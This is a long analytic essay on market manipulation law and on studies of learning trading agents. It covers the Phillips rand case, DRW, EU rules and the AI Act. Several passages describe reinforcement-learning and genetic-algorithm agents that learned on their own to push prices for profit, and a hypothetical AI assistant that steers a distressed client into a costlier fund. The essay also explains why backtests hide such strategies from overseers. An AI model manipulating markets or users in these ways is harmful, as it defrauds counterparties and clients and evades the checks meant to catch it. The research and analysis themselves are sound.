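Phillips argued that he had a legitimate reason to buy rand. Once the option paid out, his fund would no longer benefit if the rand kept rising, so he said he was buying rand to replace that exposure. He wanted the trial judge to tell jurors that they could convict only if his sole intent was to deceive the other party to the option.

The judge instead gave them a but-for test. Phillips's trades were manipulative unless he would have made them "at the same time and in the same manner" for the legitimate purpose. If he would have, it did not matter whether he also meant to mislead people. Knowing that his trades would move the exchange rate was not enough to make them manipulative.

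The Second Circuit approved the instruction and rejected the sole-intent standard. People who commit fraud often have more than one reason for what they do, and the law usually requires only that an intent to deceive be one of them. When Congress wants to require a sole intent, it says so. The judges knew of no case of commodities or securities fraud in which a court had required one.

These rules give different answers when motives are mixed.

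| Why the trader traded | One bad purpose is enough | But-for test | Sole-intent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to move the price | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| For both reasons, when the honest one would not have been enough | Manipulation | Manipulation | Lawful |
| For both reasons, when the honest one would have been enough | Manipulation | Lawful | Lawful |
| For an honest reason, knowing that the price would move | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

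Suppose Phillips really wanted some extra rand, but would never have bought 9 billion of them at two in the morning on a holiday. A jury applying a sole-intent test would acquit him, but one applying a but-for test would not. The judges nevertheless remarked that the instructions, taken as a whole, were "virtually indistinguishable" from the standard he had asked for. That is hard to accept logically, although the difference may not have mattered to this jury, which had read his messages. Others have also conflated the two tests. A 2008 column from the law firm Akin Gump describes Holwell's rule in *Masri* as a sole-intent standard, and Holwell's own wording is loose enough to encourage this.

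Phillips also wanted conviction to require proof of an artificial price, meaning one that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. US commodities law had traditionally required this for manipulation. But the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a separate ban on manipulative or deceptive schemes connected with swaps, a class of contracts that includes his option. Congress copied the wording from securities law, where courts look for fraudulent intent and do not require that the scheme moved the price. The Second Circuit held that a fraud charge under the new ban does not require an artificial price. The older charge still exists and requires that the trader intentionally caused an artificial price, but does not require intent to defraud.

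This matters a good deal to prosecutors. A month earlier, WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* had called manipulation extremely difficult to prove, often because it requires showing that the price was artificial.

Phillips lost his other arguments too. He had traded from South Africa through Singapore, but US law applied to him because an American unit of Morgan Stanley owed the $20 million and JPMorgan had guaranteed it. The deception was material, since bankers from both firms testified that they would want to know if a customer was trading to trigger an option. Congress had left ordinary currency trades largely unregulated, but that did not entitle him to use them to cheat on a regulated contract. He also had fair notice, even though nobody had brought a case quite like this before, because he was a licensed trader who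 had passed an exam on the relevant law.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Phillips's appeal. Lambert (2026), in *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*, overstates this decision by writing that the justices "fully backed" the conviction. They gave no reasons, and declining to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits.

### Policing thought

In *Open Market Manipulation* (2019), Millar and Pantano argued that regulators who rely on intent alone have become "Thought Police." They are defense lawyers and write as advocates, but their argument deserves an answer. They point out that an order on an open market communicates only that somebody will buy or sell a certain amount at a certain price, whatever the trader secretly hopes for. Two traders can therefore send the market the same true message, and an intent test will punish only one of them.

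In a footnote, Holwell suggested a reply much like Thel's, that a purchase made to move the price sends a false message. The economics partly supports him, since such a purchase does fool dealers. But dealers make the same mistake when someone buys on a hunch, and nobody calls that person a manipulator, so the false signal can't be the whole difference. The manipulator also sets out to cause the mistake and plans to profit from it. That seems a good enough reason to treat her differently, as it does for the passenger who bumps his rival off the subway.

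An intent test for market manipulation doesn't punish thought alone, because the trader must also have traded. In the Second Circuit's *SEC v. Vali Mgmt. Partners* (2022), the defendants complained that a jury could have found them liable for a "subjective hope" that the market would move. The judges answered that the jury also had to find an act that sent a false signal about prices or about supply and demand.

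Millar and Pantano would allow few schemes that Holwell would prohibit. They would require regulators to prove a misrepresentation, control over the price or an artificial price, and they accept that flooding a market with orders at the close could qualify. They disagree with Holwell mainly about traders whose purpose is clear but whose effect on the price is small or doubtful, as in *CFTC v. Wilson and DRW*, where the judge refused to treat intent as proof of an artificial price.

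Honest traders try to influence prices all the time, which is another problem for an intent test. Phillips's lawyers gave the example of iceberg orders, in which a trader reveals a large order in small pieces so that sellers won't realize how much she wants to buy and raise their prices. She would not trade this way if she did not want to mislead them, so a literal reading of the but-for test would make her a manipulator.

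The Second Circuit dealt with this in a footnote, noting that the jury also had to find, beyond a reasonable doubt, that Phillips intended to defraud someone and knew he was breaking the law. Ordinary iceberg orders involve neither. Those extra requirements protect the iceberg trader in criminal court, but an overseer who borrowed only the but-for test would have to define the suspect purpose more narrowly. Defining it as "moving the price to collect on a linked position" rather than "misleading other traders" would exclude iceberg orders and still cover Phillips.

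A narrower definition does not solve every case. While Phillips was selling dollars for rand, Morgan Stanley was doing the reverse, and may well have sold him much of the rand he bought. It was hedging its exposure to the option, but its trades also helped to keep the rate above 12.50. Phillips argued that if he was deceiving Morgan Stanley, then Morgan Stanley was deceiving him. The judges replied that the bank was not on trial, and that he had not suggested it meant to break the law. Their reply was enough to decide his appeal, but it leaves open how to classify a bank that trades purely to hold a rate away from the level at which it would have to pay. Lambert mentions "another party defending the level" as if it were normal business.

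Millar and Pantano warn that this uncertainty will make trading more expensive for everyone, because traders who fear a hostile reading of their motives will post fewer bids and offers. A compliance department can only record the purpose of a trade in advance and hope that a regulator believes it. Millar and Pantano do not estimate how much trading this deters. The worry about deterring trades was also one of Holwell's reasons for choosing the but-for test over a rule that any bad purpose is enough.

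### Purpose without messages

Phillips explained his aim to a banker in messages sent on a platform that kept a record. Few people who have read about his case will do the same. In its 2008 column, Akin Gump was already telling defense lawyers that clients should document their legitimate strategies and avoid "overly colorful or inflammatory words" in emails and instant messages. If an intent test depended on confessions, it would catch people who put their aims in writing, and everyone else would learn not to.

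An open admission doesn't guarantee a conviction either. Avraham Eisenberg borrowed over $100 million from a cryptocurrency platform after his own purchases inflated the value of his collateral, and four days later he publicly described his "legal open market actions." According to WilmerHale, the judge agreed that he had manipulated the price but vacated the manipulation and commodities fraud convictions because the prosecution had not shown that the crimes took place in New York. The judge also acquitted him of wire fraud because he had told the platform nothing false.

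When there are no messages, courts infer purpose from the trades. Nobody produced an incriminating statement by Saba, so comparing his trades with Phillips's shows what an overseer can learn from a sequence alone.

| | Saba, August 1999 | Phillips, December 26, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The last ten minutes of the day, when trading is usually heavy | About 2 a.m. on a holiday, with only Asian markets open |
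| Size | 200,000 shares, more than he needed to lift the price above $5 | $725 million, stopping once the rate passed 12.50 |
| Manner | Seven orders with price limits; the floor trader testified that he was trying to limit the effect on the price | Sales at whatever price buyers were bidding |
| Afterwards | Kept the shares for three months, then delivered them under other options | Sold most of the rand two days later, after the second option had triggered |

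The most revealing comparison is the size of the trades. Saba bought more than he needed to escape his options, and Holwell counted this in his favor, as the appeals court had done for Mulheren. Phillips stopped selling as soon as the option triggered, and two days later he did the same, stopping after $35 million of a possible $100 million. Someone who wanted rand would have had no reason to stop when the exchange rate reached 12.499. An overseer who knew about the two options could have noticed this without reading any messages.

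The sequence in *Masri* was much less informative. Saba said that he bought late because he wanted to see whether he would have to take the 860,000 shares, and that cheap shares would lower the average cost of others he had to buy at $7.50. The SEC asked why he had not bought earlier, when the price was below $5, and why he needed shares at all when he already controlled millions. Both accounts are plausible, and one afternoon of trading could not show which was true.

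Intent is easier to infer from repeated conduct. Holwell noted that end-of-day purchases on many days are stronger evidence than purchases on one. In a case the SEC settled in 1977, traders had caused a stock to close above its previous sale price on about 253 of 424 trading days. It is hard to think of an innocent habit that would produce this, although no court tested the SEC's theory. In *Vali*, the SEC's expert searched the defendants' trades for layering, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The trial judge allowed the evidence because any expert could apply the same defined steps to any set of trades. The jury found the defendants liable, and each had to pay $7.5 million. But layering is easier to infer than a scheme of genuine purchases because the canceled orders are themselves suspicious.

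To apply the but-for test to a sequence, an overseer has to imagine the same trader without the suspect purpose and ask what she would have done differently. Suppose a person had placed the sixty purchases in the last half hour of trading. (Whether software can have a purpose in the relevant sense is a separate problem.) The overseer imagines that she did not hold the option that pays more when the stock closes higher, then asks whether she would still have bought in that half hour or spread her purchases over the day, whether she would have bought 4 percent of the day's volume or only 1 percent, and whether she would have split the order in the same way and accepted the same prices. The answers don't depend on whether each purchase was legal.

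The best evidence is her behavior on other days. The option probably explains much of her buying if she buys about 4 percent of the volume at the close only when an option is about to expire, and probably none of it if she buys that much whether or not she holds one. The prosecution in *Phillips* used a small version of this comparison when a trader from the fund testified that Phillips had never before told him to sell at whatever price buyers were bidding. A patient manipulator could defeat this test by also buying at the close on days when she has nothing to gain. She would have to pay for those extra trades, and that cost might be the test's most effective deterrent against someone who never writes anything down.

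## Should effect decide?

An effect test classifies a series of actions by its actual or likely effect on the person or the price. It easily handles the patient manipulator who also buys at the close on days when she has nothing to gain. Her extra purchases disguise her purpose, but they also move the price, so under this test they add to the evidence against her. An overseer can also apply the test to software without first deciding whether software has purposes.

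American and European law treat effects differently. In *CFTC v. Wilson and DRW* (2018), a federal judge in New York held that a regulator must prove that the price was artificial, even if the trader plainly meant to move it. In European law, the likely effect of a trade can make it illegal, whatever the trader intended. A related European rule has applied since 2025 to AI systems that influence people.

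### Bids that nobody accepted

DRW Investments, Don Wilson's trading firm, held a $300 million position in a new futures contract based on interest rate swaps. In a swap, one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. DRW's side of the contract gained when rates rose. Unlike an ordinary swap, which two parties arrange privately, the futures contract traded on an exchange, and each day the side that lost value had to pay the other.

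DRW thought other traders had overlooked what these daily payments were worth. Suppose its side receives $1,000 when rates have risen to 4 percent, and borrows $1,000 to pay the other side when they have fallen to 2 percent. The payments cancel out, but after a year the money it received has grown to $1,040 and it owes only $1,020 on the loan, so it is $20 ahead. Because of this advantage, called convexity, the contract was worth more to DRW's side than an ordinary swap on the same terms.

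The exchange calculated a settlement price each afternoon to work out the daily payments. Shearman & Sterling's *Following Bench Trial, Southern District Of New York Finds That CFTC Failed* lists the inputs as completed trades, published rates for ordinary swaps, and any bids and offers open during a set period. DRW regularly bid above the rates for ordinary swaps during that period. It understood and intended that its bids would affect the settlement price, and a higher price meant larger payments on the position it already held. None of its more than 2,500 bids led to a trade. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, charged DRW and Wilson with manipulation and attempted manipulation.

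Judge Richard Sullivan heard the case without a jury in 2016 and ruled for DRW in 2018. Because of when DRW placed its bids, the CFTC had charged it under the older law rather than the fraud rule applied to Phillips. The CFTC therefore had to prove that DRW could influence the price, that an artificial price existed, that DRW caused it, and that DRW specifically intended to. Nobody disputed DRW's influence, but Sullivan found no evidence of an artificial price. The CFTC had not established what the contract was worth, so it could not show that the bids were too high. It also had not shown that DRW made any bid it expected to lose money on or any bid no seller could accept, that the bids scared other traders away, or that they broke any exchange rule.

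The CFTC treated the unfilled bids as evidence that DRW wasn't really trying to trade. Sullivan disagreed because, as the CFTC admitted, anyone who thought the bids were too high could have accepted them. DRW left its bids open for long periods, and all were below its own estimate of the contract's value. One sophisticated firm agreed to a trade and then backed out after realizing, in effect, that DRW's bid was too low. "It is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties in a swap transaction," Sullivan wrote. By itself, the absence of sellers would be weak evidence that the bids weren't too high, because potential sellers may not be watching a new market with few participants. The firm that backed out is better evidence because it had looked closely at the price.

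The CFTC also argued that any price DRW's bids influenced was artificial because DRW intended to influence it. Sullivan replied that this would "effectively bar market participants with open positions from ever making additional bids." Anyone who owns something gains when its price rises, and knows that bidding for more may raise the price. The argument would also make the artificial-price requirement pointless, because proof of intent alone would satisfy it.

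Goelman's *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation* described Wilson's efforts to move the price as "admitted (and successful)." Even so, the CFTC announced in February 2019 that it would not appeal, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Declines To Appeal Ruling That It Failed To Prove Artificiality* (2019).

### What makes a price artificial

The definition of an artificial price leaves open what makes supply and demand legitimate, but self-interest doesn't make them illegitimate. *Correcting CFTC Course On Manipulative Intent* (Silverman, 2019) discusses *Indiana Farm Bureau*, a 1982 case in which traders held contracts for corn during a shortage and insisted on delivery. The CFTC's enforcement staff said the traders were forcing others to pay inflated prices to get out of the contracts. The commission accepted that this might have been the traders' only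 aim, but held that an intention to influence the price was not enough to prove manipulation.

*Henner*, a 1971 case, had the opposite outcome because the buyer had deliberately "paid more than he had to" to raise a closing price. Under this reasoning, which is close to Thel's, a price is artificial if someone sets it by overpaying on purpose. Silverman thinks this explains why DRW won. DRW raised its bids over time, but only because it had failed to find sellers at lower prices.

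The definition in *Henner* depends more on intent than it appears to. A careless or hurried buyer who overpays can produce the same closing price as a manipulator, but that price would not be artificial because she had no wish to raise it. *Henner* adds to an intent test a fact that an overseer can check, namely whether the trader passed up a better price. Phillips did this when he told his banker to sell at whatever price buyers offered. The invented trading agent is harder to judge because it split its purchase into sixty small orders, which buyers normally do to avoid overpaying. An overseer would have to show that the agent could have bought the same shares more cheaply at another time and had no good reason to wait.

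Dolgopolov (2021) also regards artificial pricing as the essence of manipulation, and compares it with price discovery, the process by which trading brings information into a price. If DRW was right about convexity, its bids contributed to price discovery by moving the settlement price closer to what the contract was worth. An overseer who looked only at how far the price moved would then have condemned the firm for correcting a mistake.

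### Harm as well as intent

Gina-Gail Fletcher, a law professor, thinks regulators lose cases like this one because they treat proof of intent as proof of harm. In *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, she proposes that real trades should count as manipulation only if regulators show both that the trader had a manipulative intent and that the trades damaged the market's efficiency or integrity.

Trades damage efficiency when they interfere with the market's ability to set an accurate price. Fletcher suggests this may be happening when one trader dominates the market, prices are volatile, or the market is illiquid. Any of these conditions should prompt the regulator to investigate further or analyze the price statistically. All three were arguably present in *Set Capital*, when Credit Suisse hedged its notes.

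The signals are only grounds for an investigation. DRW was trading a new contract, struggled to find anyone to trade with, and could move the settlement price. Two of the three conditions were arguably present, but the CFTC could not show that the price was wrong.

Domination also depends on the period over which an overseer measures it. The trading agent bought 4 percent of the day's volume. If a fifth of the day's trading took place in the last half hour, the agent accounted for 20 percent of the trading in that period. If only 8 percent did, it accounted for half. An overseer should choose the period before looking at the trades, to avoid the temptation to pick the one that makes the trader look worst.

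Fletcher uses "damage to integrity" to mean unfairness, which she defines as unjust transfers of wealth. Traders can still lose money in a fair market, but she objects when a trader's own transactions create conditions that improperly reduce the other side's chance of success. Her definition covers some schemes that barely affect efficiency. For example, Mulheren's purchases raised Gulf & Western's share price only slightly and briefly, but Boesky and Icahn profited at the company's expense.

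The weakness of this half of the proposal is that an overseer can't apply the words "unjust" and "improperly" without first answering the original question. DRW also received money from its counterparties as the settlement price rose. To decide whether that transfer was unjust, the overseer needs to know either what the contract was worth or what DRW was trying to do.

### Likely to mislead

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation (European Union, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014*, 2014) does not require the regulator to prove intent for its main trading offense. In the consolidated text (European Union, 2024), Article 12 covers any trade, order or other behavior that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or that secures, or is likely to secure, a price at "an abnormal or artificial level." The regulation remains in force, and its latest consolidated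 version dates from June 5, 2026.

This part of the article does not mention what the trader knew or wanted. By contrast, someone who spreads false information through the media is liable only if she knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. The article's examples include buying or selling at the close in a way that misleads, or is likely to mislead, investors who act on the displayed prices. Another example expressly covers orders from algorithmic trading strategies. The trading agent's firm could not avoid liability simply by showing that none of its employees wanted a higher close.

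The trader has a defense only if she proves both that she had legitimate reasons and that her conduct conformed to an accepted market practice. A national regulator decides which practices to accept, considering factors such as transparency and the effect on liquidity. It must notify the EU's securities regulator at least three months before a practice takes effect and review the practice at least every two years. Acceptance in one market applies in another only if the authorities there agree.

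Suppose a pension fund makes the same sixty purchases in the last half hour to invest its members' contributions. Its reasons are legitimate, but the defense is unavailable unless a regulator has accepted the practice. The fund must instead argue that its purchases sent no false signal and produced no artificial price. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on how "false," "misleading" and "artificial" are defined. The regulation lists indicators for these terms but describes the list as non-exhaustive. If an overseer defines "artificial" as in *Henner*, it must consider purpose again, although the main definition does not mention it.

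The regulation also bans attempted manipulation. Exchanges and trading firms must look for suspicious orders and report them without delay, even if the suspected manipulation has not succeeded.

### The objective, or the effect

The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for people. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting what people do. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first proposal covered only subliminal techniques in systems intended to change behavior. After amendments from the European Parliament, the ban also covered manipulative and deceptive techniques, and distortion that was an effect but not the objective.

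The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
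4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says the ban should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are severe.

The Commission's interpretation removes most of the intent requirement that the word "purposefully" seems to impose in the second condition. It covers techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. It also covers systems that learn to manipulate without any human wanting them to, for example because their training data contained many instances of manipulation. (The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues for this.) Manipulation that is "merely incidental"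 does not count if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. This exemption appears to partly replace intent as Carroll and colleagues used it, because it separates a fluke from behavior that a system produces reliably.

For the third condition, the Commission borrows from EU consumer law, which does not require an authority to prove that anyone's behavior changed. The practice need only be "likely" to affect an average consumer's decision, and the Commission takes "likely" to mean "capable." The EU's Court of Justice has also held, in consumer cases, that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. That is relevant to the invented investment client, who never read a false statement. The Commission also considers a decision informed only if the person understands how the AI system might affect their behavior, and the client did not know that the assistant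 had saved a note about her distress.

The fourth condition would probably be the hardest to meet in her case. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists factors for judging whether it is significant, including severity, cumulative effects, scale, the person's vulnerability and whether the harm is reversible. Suppose she moved $50,000 into a fund that charges 1 percentage point a year more. She pays about $42 extra in the first month. If her old fund would have grown by 6 percent a year after fees and the new one grows by 5, she will be about $27,700 worse off after twenty years. She could move the money back at any time, which counts against calling the harm significant, but she is less likely to do so if she doesn't realize why she moved it. An overseer can judge whether the harm is significant only from the whole trajectory, because no single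 reply cost her anything.

These rules use effect and intent in different combinations.

| Rule | Effect | Intent | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price manipulation, as in *DRW* | An artificial price | Specific intent to cause it | The trader could influence the price and caused the artificial one |
| Fletcher's proposal | Damage to efficiency or integrity | Considered together with the damage | None |
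| Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(a) | A false signal or artificial price, actual or likely | Not required | The trader can prove legitimate reasons and an accepted practice |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Material distortion of behavior, or that objective | Not required if there is the effect | A prohibited technique, and actual or likely significant harm |

The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2, 2025. The European Commission approved its guidelines in draft that month, and its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are dated July 29. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that they are non-binding and that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes an amendment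 that added prohibitions to the same article from December 2, 2026. These concern "nudification" apps and child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, so they do not bear on the client's case.

### Compared with what?

Every large trade moves prices and every good adviser changes minds, so a test that condemned all large effects would also condemn ordinary trading and advice. These rules avoid that by adding a qualification, such as "artificial" or "materially distorting," which separates manipulation from ordinary steering. Ledgerwood and Carpenter quote the economists Kyle and Viswanathan, who observe that a legal and an illegal scheme may involve identical behavior, "differing only perhaps in private information in the mind of the perpetrator." An overseer who looks only at effects has to treat the pension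 fund and the trading agent alike.

A defender of effect tests could accept this. To protect its closing price, an exchange could cap the share of the last half hour's volume that anyone may buy, including pension funds, whatever their reason for buying. The cap would be easy to enforce and would not require a theory of artificial prices, but it would make honest investors trade at times that suit them less. It would also be odd to call a pension fund a manipulator for exceeding the cap, so this reply works better as a case for limiting steering than as a definition of manipulation.

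Choosing the baseline is a harder problem. *DRW* was largely a dispute about baselines. The firm's bids looked inflated against rates for ordinary swaps but low against its own valuation, which included convexity. For conversations, the choice of baseline can reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose the fund company follows groups of 100 similar clients for a year.

| What the clients receive | Clients out of 100 who switch to the expensive fund |
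|---|---|
| A page of facts about the funds | 10 |
| The assistant with its memory turned off | 24 |
| The assistant as sold | 30 |
| Meetings with a human salesperson | 35 |

The assistant caused 20 clients to switch if it is compared with the page of facts, but prevented 5 from switching if it is compared with the salesperson. The AI Act narrows the choice of comparison because its causal test applies to the technique. If the suspect technique is the assistant's use of stored notes about distress, the natural comparison is with the same assistant without those notes, which gives an effect of 6 clients. Software is easier to oversee in this respect because a developer can turn off the memory and run the comparison, whereas nobody could rerun Phillips's night without his option.

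Even a perfect experiment would not show whether the memory changed any one client's decision. Assuming it discouraged nobody from switching, 24 of the 30 who switched would have done so anyway. The chance that it changed this client's decision is then 6 in 30, or 20 percent. That would fail a rule requiring proof that the memory probably changed her mind, but it would easily satisfy one requiring only that the technique be capable of doing so. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer may also be the wrong comparison for a system that tailors its messages to each person. An overseer would do better to test the assistant on people who, like her, had been upset by a market fall.

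### Failed attempts and late losses

If an overseer can act only after harm occurs, a manipulator whose attempt fails will escape. If the dollar had stopped falling at 12.51 rand, Phillips's option would have paid nothing that night, although his plan would have been just as bad. In *DRW*, the charge of attempted manipulation also failed, because the CFTC had not shown that the firm intended to create an artificial price. European law covers failed attempts partly through tests of likely effect. The AI Act also covers a technique whose objective is to distort behavior, even if it doesn't succeed, though significant harm must still be reasonably likely.

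Harm can also take years to appear, and by then luck has affected the result. The client's new fund might beat her old one for a decade, or an investment recommended by an honest adviser might collapse the following week. A likely-effect standard handles both cases better than a test of outcomes, because an overseer judges the conduct by what someone could reasonably have predicted at the time. The law firm Freshfields describes this as an objective assessment of the circumstances, knowledge and available information. When the client moved her money, the higher fee was known but the funds' future returns were not.

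It is hard to decide how likely an effect must be. "Capable" is a much lower standard than "probable," and almost any advertisement is capable of changing somebody's decision. Scale complicates the decision. If an assistant has a one in 200 chance of causing each user a serious loss, the loss is unlikely for any particular user, but the expected number of serious losses among a million users is 5,000. Under the Commission's guidance, scale is relevant to whether harm is significant, so an overseer who follows it would count the total as well as the risk to each person.

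Predicting effects also requires a model of how they come about, and models of markets are much better than models of conversations. Before the trading agent placed an order, an overseer could use the square-root formula to predict roughly how far its purchases would raise the stock. No comparably precise formula predicts what twelve sessions will do to a client's savings, so an overseer has to rely on experiments with users. Even in markets, predicting how far a price will move does not establish whether the new price is wrong. The CFTC knew which way DRW's bids pushed the settlement price, but it lost its case because it couldn't say what the price should have been.

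## Do trading agents learn to manipulate without being told to?

Trading agents have learned to manipulate simulated markets without being told to. Researchers have several times rewarded a learning program for profit, let it trade in a market whose prices respond to its orders, and found that it ended up pushing the price for gain. There is much less evidence from real markets, mainly because outsiders can't tell which traders use such programs.

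### Why a profit reward is enough

Most of these programs use reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive a number called the reward, and gradually favor the actions that led to higher rewards. For a trading firm, the natural reward is the growth of its total wealth:

reward = change in (cash + shares × share price + L × reference price),

where L is the size of the linked position and the reference price is whatever that position pays out on, such as a closing price or a benchmark.

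In the earlier example of a hundred purchases, the trader gained $100,000 on her linked position and lost at most $25,000 on the shares. A learning program in the same situation earns an average of at least $750 per order, so it learns to place more orders.

Without the linked position, the average reward is −$250 and the program learns to stop, much as Fischel and Ross would predict. If orders don't move the price, the linked position gains nothing from them, so the program has no reason to push. The reward also counts a dollar from moving the price the same as a dollar from a good forecast, so the program can prefer whichever is easier to get without any concept of manipulation.

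### Losing on the trades, gaining on the benchmark

Some of the earliest experiments on this question used such a linked position. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) simulated a market in which many simple programmed traders traded with one another. A later version, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), gave one trader a holding tied to a benchmark calculated from the market's own trades, and used reinforcement learning to find a strategy for it. The other traders were "zero-intelligence" programs, which choose their prices partly at random and never adapt.

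The learning agent did worse in the market than it would have by trading normally, but its gain on the benchmark was larger than this shortfall. Its losing trades and profitable side position repeat the pattern of *Mulheren* and *Phillips*, although nobody had given it information about either case.

Shearer and Rauterberg also measured who gained and lost from the manipulation. They calculated each trader's surplus, the difference between what a share is worth to the trader and the price the trader pays or receives. Manipulation reduced the total surplus from trading, but the traders as a group still gained once the manipulator's benchmark profit was included. Suppose manipulation reduces the traders' total surplus by $40 and earns the manipulator $100 on the benchmark. The traders as a group are $60 better off, but whoever holds the other side of the benchmark contracts loses $100, for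 a net loss of $40 across everyone involved.

This partly answers the complaint in *DRW* that nobody had explained how such trades harm a market. A manipulator who buys shares she doesn't want may keep them from somebody who values them more, which is a net loss and not just a transfer. The size of the loss may differ in a real market, because traders there would notice a distorted benchmark and change their behavior. The researchers also supplied the linked position, so the agent only had to discover how to exploit it.

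### Why past prices hide the problem

A program can learn to manipulate without a linked position if other investors follow trends. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) simulated a market with one stock and 900 investors, who forecast the price from the stock's fundamental value, its recent trend and random noise. The trading agent chose 800 times in each run whether to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing.

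Mizuta used a genetic algorithm that began with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions each. In each generation, it kept the 400 most profitable lists and changed the others, partly by combining pieces of the ones it kept and partly at random. This continued for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated runs.

In the winning list, the agent bought heavily near the start, which raised the price. Trend-following investors kept pushing it up after the agent slowed its buying, and the agent sold to them at the higher prices. The agent could not profit simply by leaving the price too high at the end, because Mizuta valued any leftover shares at the stock's fundamental value.

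Mizuta then retrained the agent with prices that did not respond to its trades. This imitates backtesting, the usual way to evaluate a trading program, in which developers calculate what it would have earned at past prices. The agent now bought because the stock was below its fundamental value, which is ordinary investing, and no manipulation appeared.

Mizuta concludes that a firm need not worry about an agent discovering manipulation if the agent learns only from backtests. That seems right, but the protection ends if the agent keeps learning once it trades live. Backtesting is also a poor way to inspect a finished agent. If a compliance officer ran Mizuta's winning list against past prices, its early purchases would not raise those prices, and the trades would look like those of an eccentric investor with mediocre results.

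The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge, but not how often. Mizuta ran the full procedure only once, and argues that one example is enough to show that it is possible. The simulated investors gave recent trends up to 100 times the maximum weight they could give fundamental value, so they were unusually easy to influence. They also behaved identically in all 15 million runs except when the agent's trades affected them. The winning list may therefore be closer to a memorized sequence for one market than to a strategy that would work in another.

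### Learning in 500 attempts

Nobody could practice 15 million times with real money. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent for only 500 rounds in a market with no linked position and no trend followers. The agent had to start and finish each 21-step round with no shares.

The opportunity came from the way orders moved the price. An order of size v shifted it permanently by

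θ × v^0.1,

where θ is a constant, so larger orders had only slightly more impact than small ones. Twenty purchases of one share each would raise the price by 20θ, while a single sale of twenty shares would lower it by only 20^0.1 × θ, or about 1.35θ. Fox and colleagues' manipulator, Mani, needed this kind of asymmetry between buying and selling. The agent also paid a trading cost that rose with the square of each order's size, which limited how much it could profitably trade.

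The agent received only the time, the price and its own holdings as inputs, not these equations. By the end of training, it bought a little in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last one.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a planner that knew the form of the equations but had to estimate their constants from sample orders. They tested each method in 1,000 new rounds and repeated the planner's whole procedure 100 times because its estimates varied a lot.

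| Volatility per step | Learning agent, 500 rounds | Planner, 500 sample orders | Planner, 5,000 sample orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |

*Average profit per round, in ten-thousandths of the model's price unit.*

At the two lower volatilities, the agent's profits were statistically significant. With the same amount of data, the planner lost money on average at every volatility level, because 500 sample orders gave it very noisy estimates of the constants. A firm that knows too little about a market to plan a manipulation might therefore still train an agent that carries one out.

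The profits were small and unreliable. At the middle volatility, the agent's average profit was about a fifteenth of the typical variation between rounds. At the highest volatility, which the researchers based on Microsoft's stock in April 2018, they could not distinguish the profit from luck. They conclude that high volatility prevents anyone from exploiting the opportunity, even where it exists.

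That conclusion may be too reassuring. The researchers calculated the noise of 0.0168 for an entire order lasting 0.39 of a trading day, but their equations appear to add that much at each of the 21 steps. If the noise were spread over the whole order, it would be about 0.0037 per step, much closer to the value in the row where the agent succeeded.

However, the agent may have discovered less than it seems. The reward at each step favored buying in itself, and when the researchers reversed a sign in the reward, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. The agent also had to finish with no shares, which forced a single large closing trade. In this market, a slow build-up followed by a quick exit is close to the most profitable pattern anyway. The agent did learn how much to trade, since its orders shrank during training until the gain exceeded their costs.

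Even so, a real firm could manage 500 rounds. If each round lasted 0.39 of a day, an agent trading one stock would finish in 195 trading days, or about nine months.

Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers gave an agent manipulative actions, such as spoofing (placing orders with no intention of trading), and the agent learned only when to use them. The experiment shows when manipulation is profitable under various costs and penalties, but it is weaker evidence that an agent would come up with manipulation by itself.

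### Agents that inflate a price together

A real market may contain many learning programs, and each one's best strategy depends on what the others do. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes two studies of this problem he did with fellow economists Winston Dou and Yan Ji.

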